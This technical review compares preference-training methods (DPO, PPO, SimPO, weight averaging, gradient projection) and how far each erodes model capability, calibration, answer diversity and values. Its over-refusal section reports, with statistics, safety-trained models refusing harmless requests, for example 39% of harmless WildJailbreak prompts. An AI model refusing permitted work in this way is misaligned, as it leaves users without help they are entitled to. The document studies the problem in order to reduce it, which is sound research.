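| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| IPO | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO with retention term | 1.693 | 1.463 | 1.638 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.744 |

Policies A and B score the same under DPO and IPO. With the retention term, A scores better than B, but B still scores better than the reference model. B scores worse than the reference model only under DPO-Positive.

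There is little evidence that IPO or DPO-Positive reduces the alignment tax. IPO's resistance to over-optimisation, described earlier, was shown only for summary quality. In two settings reported in *SimPO*, IPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was lower than DPO's (14.4% against 18.2%, and 35.6% against 40.3%), so IPO's limit may reduce the alignment gain. In Li's tests, neither method significantly outperformed DPO on GSM8K, and DPO had lost so little on the general benchmarks that IPO had hardly any tax to remove.

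### Length-normalised losses

SimPO addresses a mismatch between what DPO rewards and how a model writes. DPO's implicit reward compares the policy with the reference model, but the policy generates text from its own probabilities alone. Among UltraFeedback pairs that DPO ranked correctly by implicit reward, the chosen response still had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one in almost half. SimPO trains on that average directly and drops the reference model:

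$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a target that the difference should exceed. Dividing by length stops the model from lowering the loss by favouring long answers. On the Mistral base model, SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Without length normalisation, SimPO's rate fell to 11.9% and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting $\gamma = 0$ instead reduced the rate to 16.8%. Increasing $\gamma$ kept improving the ranking of held-out pairs, but the win rate eventually fell as the chosen responses became less likely.

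Dropping the reference model cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. It also meant that nothing in the loss explicitly kept the model close to the starting model. The measured KL divergence stayed fairly small in these runs, but *SimPO* acknowledges that the loss could in principle fall while the model degenerates.

SimPO's better win rates do not show that it retains capabilities better. In Li's experiments, it did slightly worse than the other methods on the general benchmarks. On MATH, which none of the models had trained on, it trailed SFT by only 0.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters. In the chemistry experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. A more recent variant, *LSC-DPO* (2026), was tested on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It showed no consistent drop from the SFT model on six benchmarks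 and performed about as well as existing methods. This is evidence that preference training need not greatly reduce capability, but not that the new objective preserves capability better than existing ones.

### Averaging the weights before and after alignment

Model averaging leaves training unchanged and combines two finished models. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before alignment and $\theta_1$ the weights after it, the averaged model has weights

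$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

If alignment moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, an average with $\alpha = 0.6$ sets it to 0.26. Trying many values of $\alpha$ traces a curve of alignment against capability without further training.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared this with other remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, then aligned it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round of alignment for the main comparison, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the model trained on those picks. This method is neither DPO nor PPO.

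As training continued, the reward rose while translation and reading comprehension steadily declined. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues tried early stopping, two penalties on changes to the weights, LoRA, a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, and a moving average of the weights during training. All of them reduced the loss of capability but also lowered the reward. Model averaging had a better Pareto frontier between reward and capability than nearly all of them. In a separate test with PPO, it kept more capability at a given reward than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 did.

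#### Different layers, different rates

Lin and colleagues divided the network's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the eight or so layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the benchmark scores of the aligned model. They saw the same pattern in models trained with DPO and PPO.

Lin and colleagues suggest that early layers represent basic features of language, which chat and the benchmarks both need. The two models may have learned different features that serve the same purpose. The averaged model can use both, so it is less likely to fail when one feature is unreliable. Later layers are more specialised, and combining features for unrelated tasks brings no such benefit. The researchers prove a version of this for a simple classifier, and the explanation is plausible but unproven for a full language model.

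They used the finding to give each of the three blocks its own $\alpha$. Their method keeps the mean of the three rates fixed and, without using benchmark data, picks the combination that makes high-reward answers from the aligned model most likely. This gave a better frontier than a single rate for models trained with DPO, PPO and best-of-32. Using six or nine blocks was slightly worse than using three, probably because the extra rates overfitted the reward.

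The method also helped Zephyr-7B-β, a public model based on Mistral and trained with DPO:

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the rise in win rate amounts to about ten answers and could be chance. The result still suggests that averaging recovered some reading ability without obviously reducing chat quality.

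Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, that value keeps only a fifth of the change made by alignment, which is difficult to reconcile with an unchanged reward. Sweeping $\alpha$ on one's own model is therefore safer than copying the number.

### Projecting out the conflict with capability

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues use orthogonal gradient projection. This method estimates which directions in the space of weights matter for existing abilities and keeps each step of safety training from moving the weights along them.

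The program calculates the gradient of the loss on a small set of reference examples for each ability. It turns these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $U$, and subtracts the part of the safety gradient that lies along them:

$$\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g)$$

A model with two weights makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the capability loss has gradient $(3, 4)$ and the safety loss has gradient $g = (2, -4)$. The capability gradient has length 5, so its direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The safety gradient's component along $u$ is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 4 = -2$. Removing it gives

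$$\tilde g = (2, -4) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4)$$

which is perpendicular to $(3, 4)$. With a step size of 0.1, the expected changes in the two losses are:

| Step | Change in weights | Change in safety loss | Change in capability loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | (−0.2, 0.4) | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Projected | (−0.32, 0.24) | −1.6 | 0 |

The projected step keeps 80% of the safety improvement and removes the expected capability loss. It also reduces the safety loss faster than any other step of the same length that leaves the capability loss unchanged.

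The guarantee holds only for small steps and for the chosen reference losses. If an optimiser such as AdamW rescales the projected gradient, the actual step may no longer be perpendicular. The formula also removes any part of the safety gradient that would have improved capability, because it ignores the sign of the component.

#### Results with DPO

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety pairs. They used 200 reference examples for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness, and recalculated the directions every five DPO steps. They compared the method with weight averaging, LoRA and replay, which added 10,000 general preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

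Averaging their published scores over four safety tests and over six other benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval, gives the figures below. Each entry is the alignment tax followed by the safety gain, in points, relative to the model before DPO:

| Method | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 9.0 / 10.3 | 1.7 / 16.9 |
| DPO, then weight averaging | 0.9 / 7.5 | 0.8 / 7.5 |
| DPO with LoRA | 2.8 / 8.8 | 2.1 / 18.2 |
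| DPO with replay | −0.7 / −6.2 | 0.9 / 5.2 |
| DPO with gradient projection | 0.1 / 11.1 | 0.5 / 23.2 |

Projection preserved more capability and improved safety more than plain DPO on both models. For Llama, the largest recovery was on IFEval, where the score fell from 67.3 to 41.2 under plain DPO but only to 63.8 with projection. Averaging also recovered most of the lost capability, but lost some safety.

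The safety gains should be treated with some caution. Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe questions from XSTest, so needless refusals do not lower their safety average. The theory also does not explain why projection should improve safety more than unrestricted training does. The separate scores are more informative than the summary figure, which averages percentage changes and gives projection a gain of 24.9% on Llama, against 4.5% for DPO. About four fifths of that 24.9% comes from two tests on which the original model scored below 16, so small changes in points become large percentages.

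Protection also depends on the reference examples. When Sun and colleagues used only helpfulness examples, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. It scored 3.4% when they included truthfulness examples, and the original model scored 3.3%. Without regular updates to the directions, the score was 1.5%. On mathematics, projection made little difference to DPO, raising GSM8K from 90.7% to 91.2% and lowering one of two AIME scores. Varying the number of reference examples between 50 and 200 changed IFEval scores by as much as 3 points with no clear trend, so differences of that size may be noise.

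In the SFT version, projection increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Replay took 4 hours 5 minutes.

### Adapters and replay

LoRA has inconsistent results with DPO, although it saves memory and is often described as a safeguard against forgetting because it freezes the original weights. In the table above, it reduced Llama's tax from 9.0 to 2.8 points but slightly increased Qwen's. When Sun and colleagues ran SFT before DPO, LoRA did much more damage than full training. Llama's IFEval score ended at 16.8 with LoRA and 43.3 with full training.

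The learning rate could explain part of this, because it was $10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $10^{-6}$ for full training. But Yuan's routing loss also occurred with LoRA, so training few weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

Replay has a different weakness, which is that the added data can work against the new objective. Sun and colleagues' general pairs preserved Llama's capability, but its average safety score ended lower than before training. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, which favours helpful answers, and this may have counteracted the training to refuse. Replay worked better in the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, where adding mathematics pairs to chat training preserved mathematical ability without reducing the chat gain. The results probably differ because the mathematics pairs did not conflict with the chat objective.

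Replaying pretraining text avoids preference pairs that contradict the safety data, but this text covers a very wide range of abilities. Using the best-of-32 method, Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Replay did better than model averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest sample was far below 1% of the model's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, so it may have missed much of what the model needed to keep.

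### Which remedies also work for RLHF?

Most remedies with direct evidence of retained capability are not specific to DPO. Model averaging improved the trade-off after both PPO and DPO. Gradient projection needs only a gradient, and Sun and colleagues also used it successfully with SFT. A related method by Sun, Liu and colleagues, described earlier, kept safety updates from conflicting with reasoning during reinforcement learning. LoRA and replay work with both DPO and PPO, and OpenAI's PPO-ptx was a form of replay.

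DPO's $\beta$ corresponds directly to the KL penalty in PPO, and low values carry a similar danger in both. In Lin and colleagues' PPO runs, lowering the penalty from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, but below 0.05 the model collapsed before reaching its best score.

IPO and DPO-Positive repair weaknesses that arise because DPO trains the policy on fixed preference pairs, which PPO does not do. They could bring DPO closer to RLHF, but they are not evidence that DPO starts with an advantage.

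At the same reward, Lin and colleagues' best-of-32 method consistently kept more capability than DPO, although they call the comparison unfair because DPO does not optimise the reward directly. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe their findings as consistent with DPO reducing capability less than other RLHF algorithms do.

DPO's clearer advantage here is that searching for good settings takes less compute. In the Tülu 3 comparison, one PPO run used as much compute as about 14 DPO runs, enough to try several values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ and measure the capability loss at each.

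## Which losses do capability benchmarks miss?

Capability benchmarks count correct answers to fixed questions. A model can keep its scores on them and still refuse harmless requests, write nearly the same answer every time, or become more confident than its accuracy justifies. Training on one value or preference can also weaken others. Few studies measure these losses for DPO and RLHF on the same model, and the better method differs from one loss to another.

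### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is a side effect of safety training in which a model declines a request that is safe to answer, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) argues that training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse prompts that it represents in a similar way, including some harmless ones. After SFT on refusals, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused over 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. The same could happen in DPO when the chosen response to a dangerous prompt is a refusal.

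General benchmarks miss over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests, because questions about algebra or history rarely sound dangerous. Researchers test for it with XSTest and OR-Bench, which include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

DPO's effect on refusals depends heavily on the preference pairs. *DOG-DPO* (2026) compares ways of selecting 30,000 safety pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With pairs selected by the SDPO method, the model resisted every attack in three tests, including WildJailbreak, but it also refused 39% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The methods that select pairs without first training a DPO model did not cause this problem. General chat pairs can instead reduce refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on Chatbot Arena votes lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 9.1 points in one model, and by 6.8 points in a version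 whose late pretraining included safety data.

The wording of the refusals matters too. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model whose developers first used refusals written by people as the chosen responses. The SFT model gave this text a low probability, and training on it inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting. The developers then used a system prompt to get refusals from the model itself, and DPO on those avoided both problems. Another precaution is to include pairs that reward answering. The DPO data in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) has 14,909 pairs for short harmless requests and 3,390 across three categories of harmful ones.

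In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), adding DPO after SFT cut false refusals in Hausa to 11%, while the model still refused every harmful prompt. But the refusals became less fluent. Judges rated 45% of the refusals as medium or high quality after the better SFT run, and only 5% to 6% after DPO.

#### DPO and PPO on the same data

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared DPO and PPO directly. They trained LLaMA-7B on a mixture of general and safety preferences and used Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. The first three rows give the share of harmless prompts that each model refused, and the last three give the share of harmful prompts that it answered. Each entry has the result at a sampling temperature of 0.1 followed by the result at 1.0:

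| Test | SFT | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused, AlpacaFarm | 1.1% / 1.2% | 1.4% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Refused, AlpacaEval | 1.2% / 1.4% | 2.2% / 2.2% | 0.9% / 5.2% |
| Refused, Sequential Instructions | 1.3% / 9.0% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| Answered, PKU-SafeRLHF | 17.4% / 19.5% | 1.9% / 1.5% | 6.1% / 5.2% |
| Answered, BeaverTails | 57.9% / 58.1% | 12.6% / 11.0% | 18.0% / 17.9% |
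| Answered, DataAdvisor | 91.4% / 91.3% | 2.6% / 2.4% | 0.4% / 2.0% |

DPO answered fewer harmful prompts than PPO on two of the three safety datasets, and neither method consistently refused fewer harmless ones. However, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions rather than requests that sound dangerous, so the test was easy. Janiak and colleagues also chose PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that. PPO can therefore cause serious over-refusal too, and its low false-refusal rates here partly reflect this tuning.

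Over-refusal is mainly a change in behaviour. A model that declines to explain how to kill a process can usually still explain it, and may do so if the request is reworded. The Index developers got refusals from their SFT model with a system prompt alone, so the same weights could produce either an answer or a refusal. None of these studies tested whether a prompt can undo refusals instilled by training.

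### Less variety and uneven transfer

Researchers were concerned about the variety of models' answers before most work on DPO. According to a summary by Janiak and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that models trained by RLHF with PPO handled unfamiliar prompts better than those trained by SFT but gave less varied answers.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated this kind of comparison with newer models and more methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles as well. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with one written by a person. The table gives the share of comparisons that the model won:

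| Method | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 39.0% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 48.2% | 41.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 51.1% | 42.8% |

Llama models trained on Reddit with DPO, PPO and GRPO scored within two points of one another on news, where DPO beat SFT by 22 points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO transfer poorly, because Llama's win rate was 31.8 points lower on news than on Reddit after DPO and only 3.8 points lower after GRPO. DPO's gap is large because the model did so well on Reddit. Much of what it learned there did not carry over, but it did not get worse at news. OLMo showed no such gap after DPO. In a second task, where models trained on engineering questions answered cooking questions, the gaps were small for most methods.

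To measure variety, Karouzos and colleagues had the Llama models write 16 summaries of each of 500 texts at a temperature of 1. They converted each summary into a vector that represents its meaning, and defined semantic diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between the vectors. SFT had the highest diversity and DPO scored 0.23. PPO and GRPO scored about 0.10 higher than the offline methods. Of the losses in this section, this one shows the clearest advantage for reinforcement learning, but the evidence is limited to one task and one model family.

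The choice of data can reduce diversity even more. In another condition, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the chosen summaries of news articles, and the existing summaries were the rejected ones. DPO's win rate on news rose sharply to 78.5%, but semantic diversity, which win rate does not measure, fell to 0.06 or 0.07 for all the offline methods.

Janiak and colleagues found smaller differences in variety. Their combined score, an average of three measures, was 0.469 for SFT, 0.474 for DPO and 0.480 for PPO on familiar prompts at a temperature of 1. But the measure based on meaning fell after every kind of preference training except ORPO, so averaging hid some of the loss.

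The paper's results on transfer are harder to interpret. The measure was how often an answer was at least as factually accurate as a reference answer. At a temperature of 0.1, DPO scored 63.4% on AlpacaEval and 82.7% on a set of harder instructions, while PPO scored 58.9% and 74.5%. But another table in the same paper implies 65.7% and 84.2% for PPO at that temperature, which would put it slightly ahead of DPO. KTO scored 65.8% and 83.9%, so DPO is not clearly the best method whichever PPO figures are correct.

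Some of the lost variety can be recovered without further training. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the DPO model's combined diversity score from 0.152 to 0.474, with little change in factual accuracy, although its answers became less concise. This remedy has limits, because the summaries with a diversity of 0.06 were already sampled at 1.0. These experiments did not test whether asking for several different answers would help.

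The transfer gap looks more like the result of too little training on news than a lost ability. When Karouzos and colleagues added news examples to SFT before running DPO on Reddit preferences, Llama's win rate on news rose from 58.1% to 68.5%. The cooking answers suggest a change in style. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model wrote mostly about preventing smoke and fires. A prompt might correct that, but the judge often accepted such answers.

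### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the chosen option relative to the others. For open questions, researchers can ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

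The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_b$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 35 right, then gives 50 with 60% confidence and gets 28 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points in the first group and 4 points in the second. The groups are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.12.

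A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that ranking answers by confidence separates right from wrong no better than chance.

#### Why preference training causes overconfidence

SFT rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. If 70% of the examples for a question give one answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer 70% probability. Under the RLHF objective, if people prefer one response to another 73% of the time (a reward gap of 1), the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the other by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. DPO has the same optimum under ideal conditions, and with one label per pair its loss favours even larger margins.

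Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. This is plausible, though their experiments do not isolate the mechanism. On a mixture of general, medical and science questions, three public models trained with DPO had an expected calibration error between 0.16 and 0.20, compared with 0.14 for Vicuna-7B, which the paper classes as an RLHF model. This does not show that RLHF preserves calibration better, because the base models differ and Vicuna's developers describe its training as supervised fine-tuning.

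#### A comparison on identical data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data for 1,600 steps each. These are the averages over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
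| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The abstract states that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both lowered the expected calibration error (ECE). Higher accuracy explains part of this, since an overconfident model becomes better calibrated when its accuracy rises and its confidence stays the same. For DPO, the accuracy gain of 3.1 points could account for about two thirds of the fall in ECE. However, DPO worsened the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.8% while the AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, so a capability benchmark would have recorded only an improvement.

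DPO had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than GRPO but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show how either method would affect a well-calibrated SFT model. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that harmless distractions in the prompt raised a DPO model's ECE by 0.02.

Poor calibration matters when a system uses confidence to decide what to do next. Xie and colleagues had a model look up background text only when its confidence fell below a threshold. The original Qwen model looked things up for 25% to 31% of questions at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 83.5%, so the threshold could be used to control how often the model looked things up.

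#### How much of the damage is reversible?

Temperature scaling corrects much of the overconfidence without retraining. It divides the model's scores for the answer options by one number, fitted on separate questions, before the scores are converted to probabilities. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Xiao and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of the DPO version of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.195 to 0.113, and that of Mistral-7B from 0.201 to 0.080. SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions reduced ECE more, to 0.024 and 0.065, with little change in scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

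A lower AUROC is a more serious loss because temperature scaling cannot correct it when the model judges its own answer with "Yes" or "No". Scaling changes the confidence values but keeps them in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. The fall on GSM8K therefore looks as if the model has partly lost its ability to recognise its own mistakes. Better wording of the question might recover some of that ability, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

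### Values that training did not target

Preference training can also change a model's judgements on matters that the data were not meant to address. Chen and Shen (2026) studied this in *Value Alignment Tax*, using ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including power, security and benevolence. Their dataset has 29,568 actions in everyday scenes, and each action supports or violates a value. A model rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after training.

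The gain is the change in the target value's average score. To calculate the tax, Chen and Shen measure how much each value's score changed from case to case, then how strongly these changes correlate across values. A high tax means that the values' scores tended to change together.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to give less weight to power and tested six checkpoints from each method:

| Checkpoint | DPO gain | DPO tax | SFT gain | SFT tax |
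| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | −0.005 | 0.122 | −0.081 | 0.124 |
| 120 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| 160 | 0.103 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.121 |
| 240 | 0.125 | 0.131 | −0.028 | 0.124 |
| 280 | 0.105 | 0.134 | −0.013 | 0.099 |
| 348 | 0.109 | 0.158 | −0.008 | 0.128 |

Chen and Shen write that SFT achieved the higher gain, but their figures show that DPO did. DPO's average tax was also slightly higher (0.135 compared with 0.118), perhaps only because SFT hardly changed the target value. Comparing checkpoints within the DPO run is more useful. Between checkpoints 120 and 348, the gain fell slightly while the tax rose from 0.126 to 0.158, so longer training changed other values without further progress on power.

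All these links between values are weak. The published formula would give a tax of at least 1 if it included each value's perfect correlation with itself, so the reported figures must exclude these self-correlations. On that basis, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values. The measure also adds every joint movement to the tax, even one that people might welcome, such as more concern for equality as the weight on power falls.

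These shifts are changes in behaviour, and prompts can produce similar ones. With four or eight example decisions in the prompt and no training, the same Qwen model gained 0.09 on power at a tax of 0.10 to 0.11. That gain is about three quarters of DPO's at checkpoint 120. The study did not test whether a prompt could restore the other values after DPO, and it did not include RLHF.

### Preferences learned in an earlier stage

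Developers often add objectives one after another, for example by training a model to be helpful and then harmless. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps the first set of preferences after training on the second. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives in sequence, with four datasets and in both orders.

They measured relative preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the model favours the chosen response more strongly than the original model did. The original model scores 50% by definition. The last column shows how much of the first stage's gain above 50% remained after the second stage:

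| First objective, then second | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% | 61.4% | 67% |
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% | 55.4% | 34% |
| Verbosity, then coherence (HelpSteer2) | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83% |
| Coherence, then verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 66.0% | 57.0% | 44% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% | 95.9% | 101% |
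| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 67.3% | 57.4% | 43% |
| Instructions, then honesty (UltraFeedback) | 85.1% | 87.8% | 108% |
| Honesty, then instructions (UltraFeedback) | 82.4% | 84.1% | 105% |

The model mostly kept the preferences it had learned strongly, while those at 66% or 67% lost between a third and two thirds of their gain. The relationship between the objectives also matters. Training on honesty alone raised instruction-following accuracy to 85.8%, so the second stage had little to overwrite. On HH-RLHF, however, the two objectives already conflicted after a single stage, with harmlessness training lowering helpfulness accuracy to 38.1% and helpfulness training lowering harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%.

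Bhandari and colleagues thought the gradients of the two objectives might point in opposite directions, but found them almost perpendicular, with a cosine between −0.007 and 0.028. Gradient projection removes the part of each training step that conflicts with an earlier ability, so it would hardly change the step if there is almost no such part. The researchers suspect that the loss comes from gradual drift or from the absence of earlier data in the second stage, but they measured gradients only in the added LoRA weights.

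On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training lowered accuracy on the helpfulness pairs by 9.9 points, even though the average margin on those pairs rose from 0.62 to 1.23. Measuring only the margin would have missed this loss, because a few pairs with very large margins can raise the average even as many others get worse.

Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed pairs and generated no text, so users might notice more or less change than these figures suggest. They also did not test an RLHF version. The decline was in a learned tendency to favour some answers, which is a change in behaviour, and accuracy stayed above 50% in every case. A system prompt asking for helpful answers might restore some of that tendency, although nobody has tested that here. Training on both objectives together is the better-supported precaution. In online DPO experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, it preserved both chat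 quality and mathematics, which training on one objective after the other did not always do.
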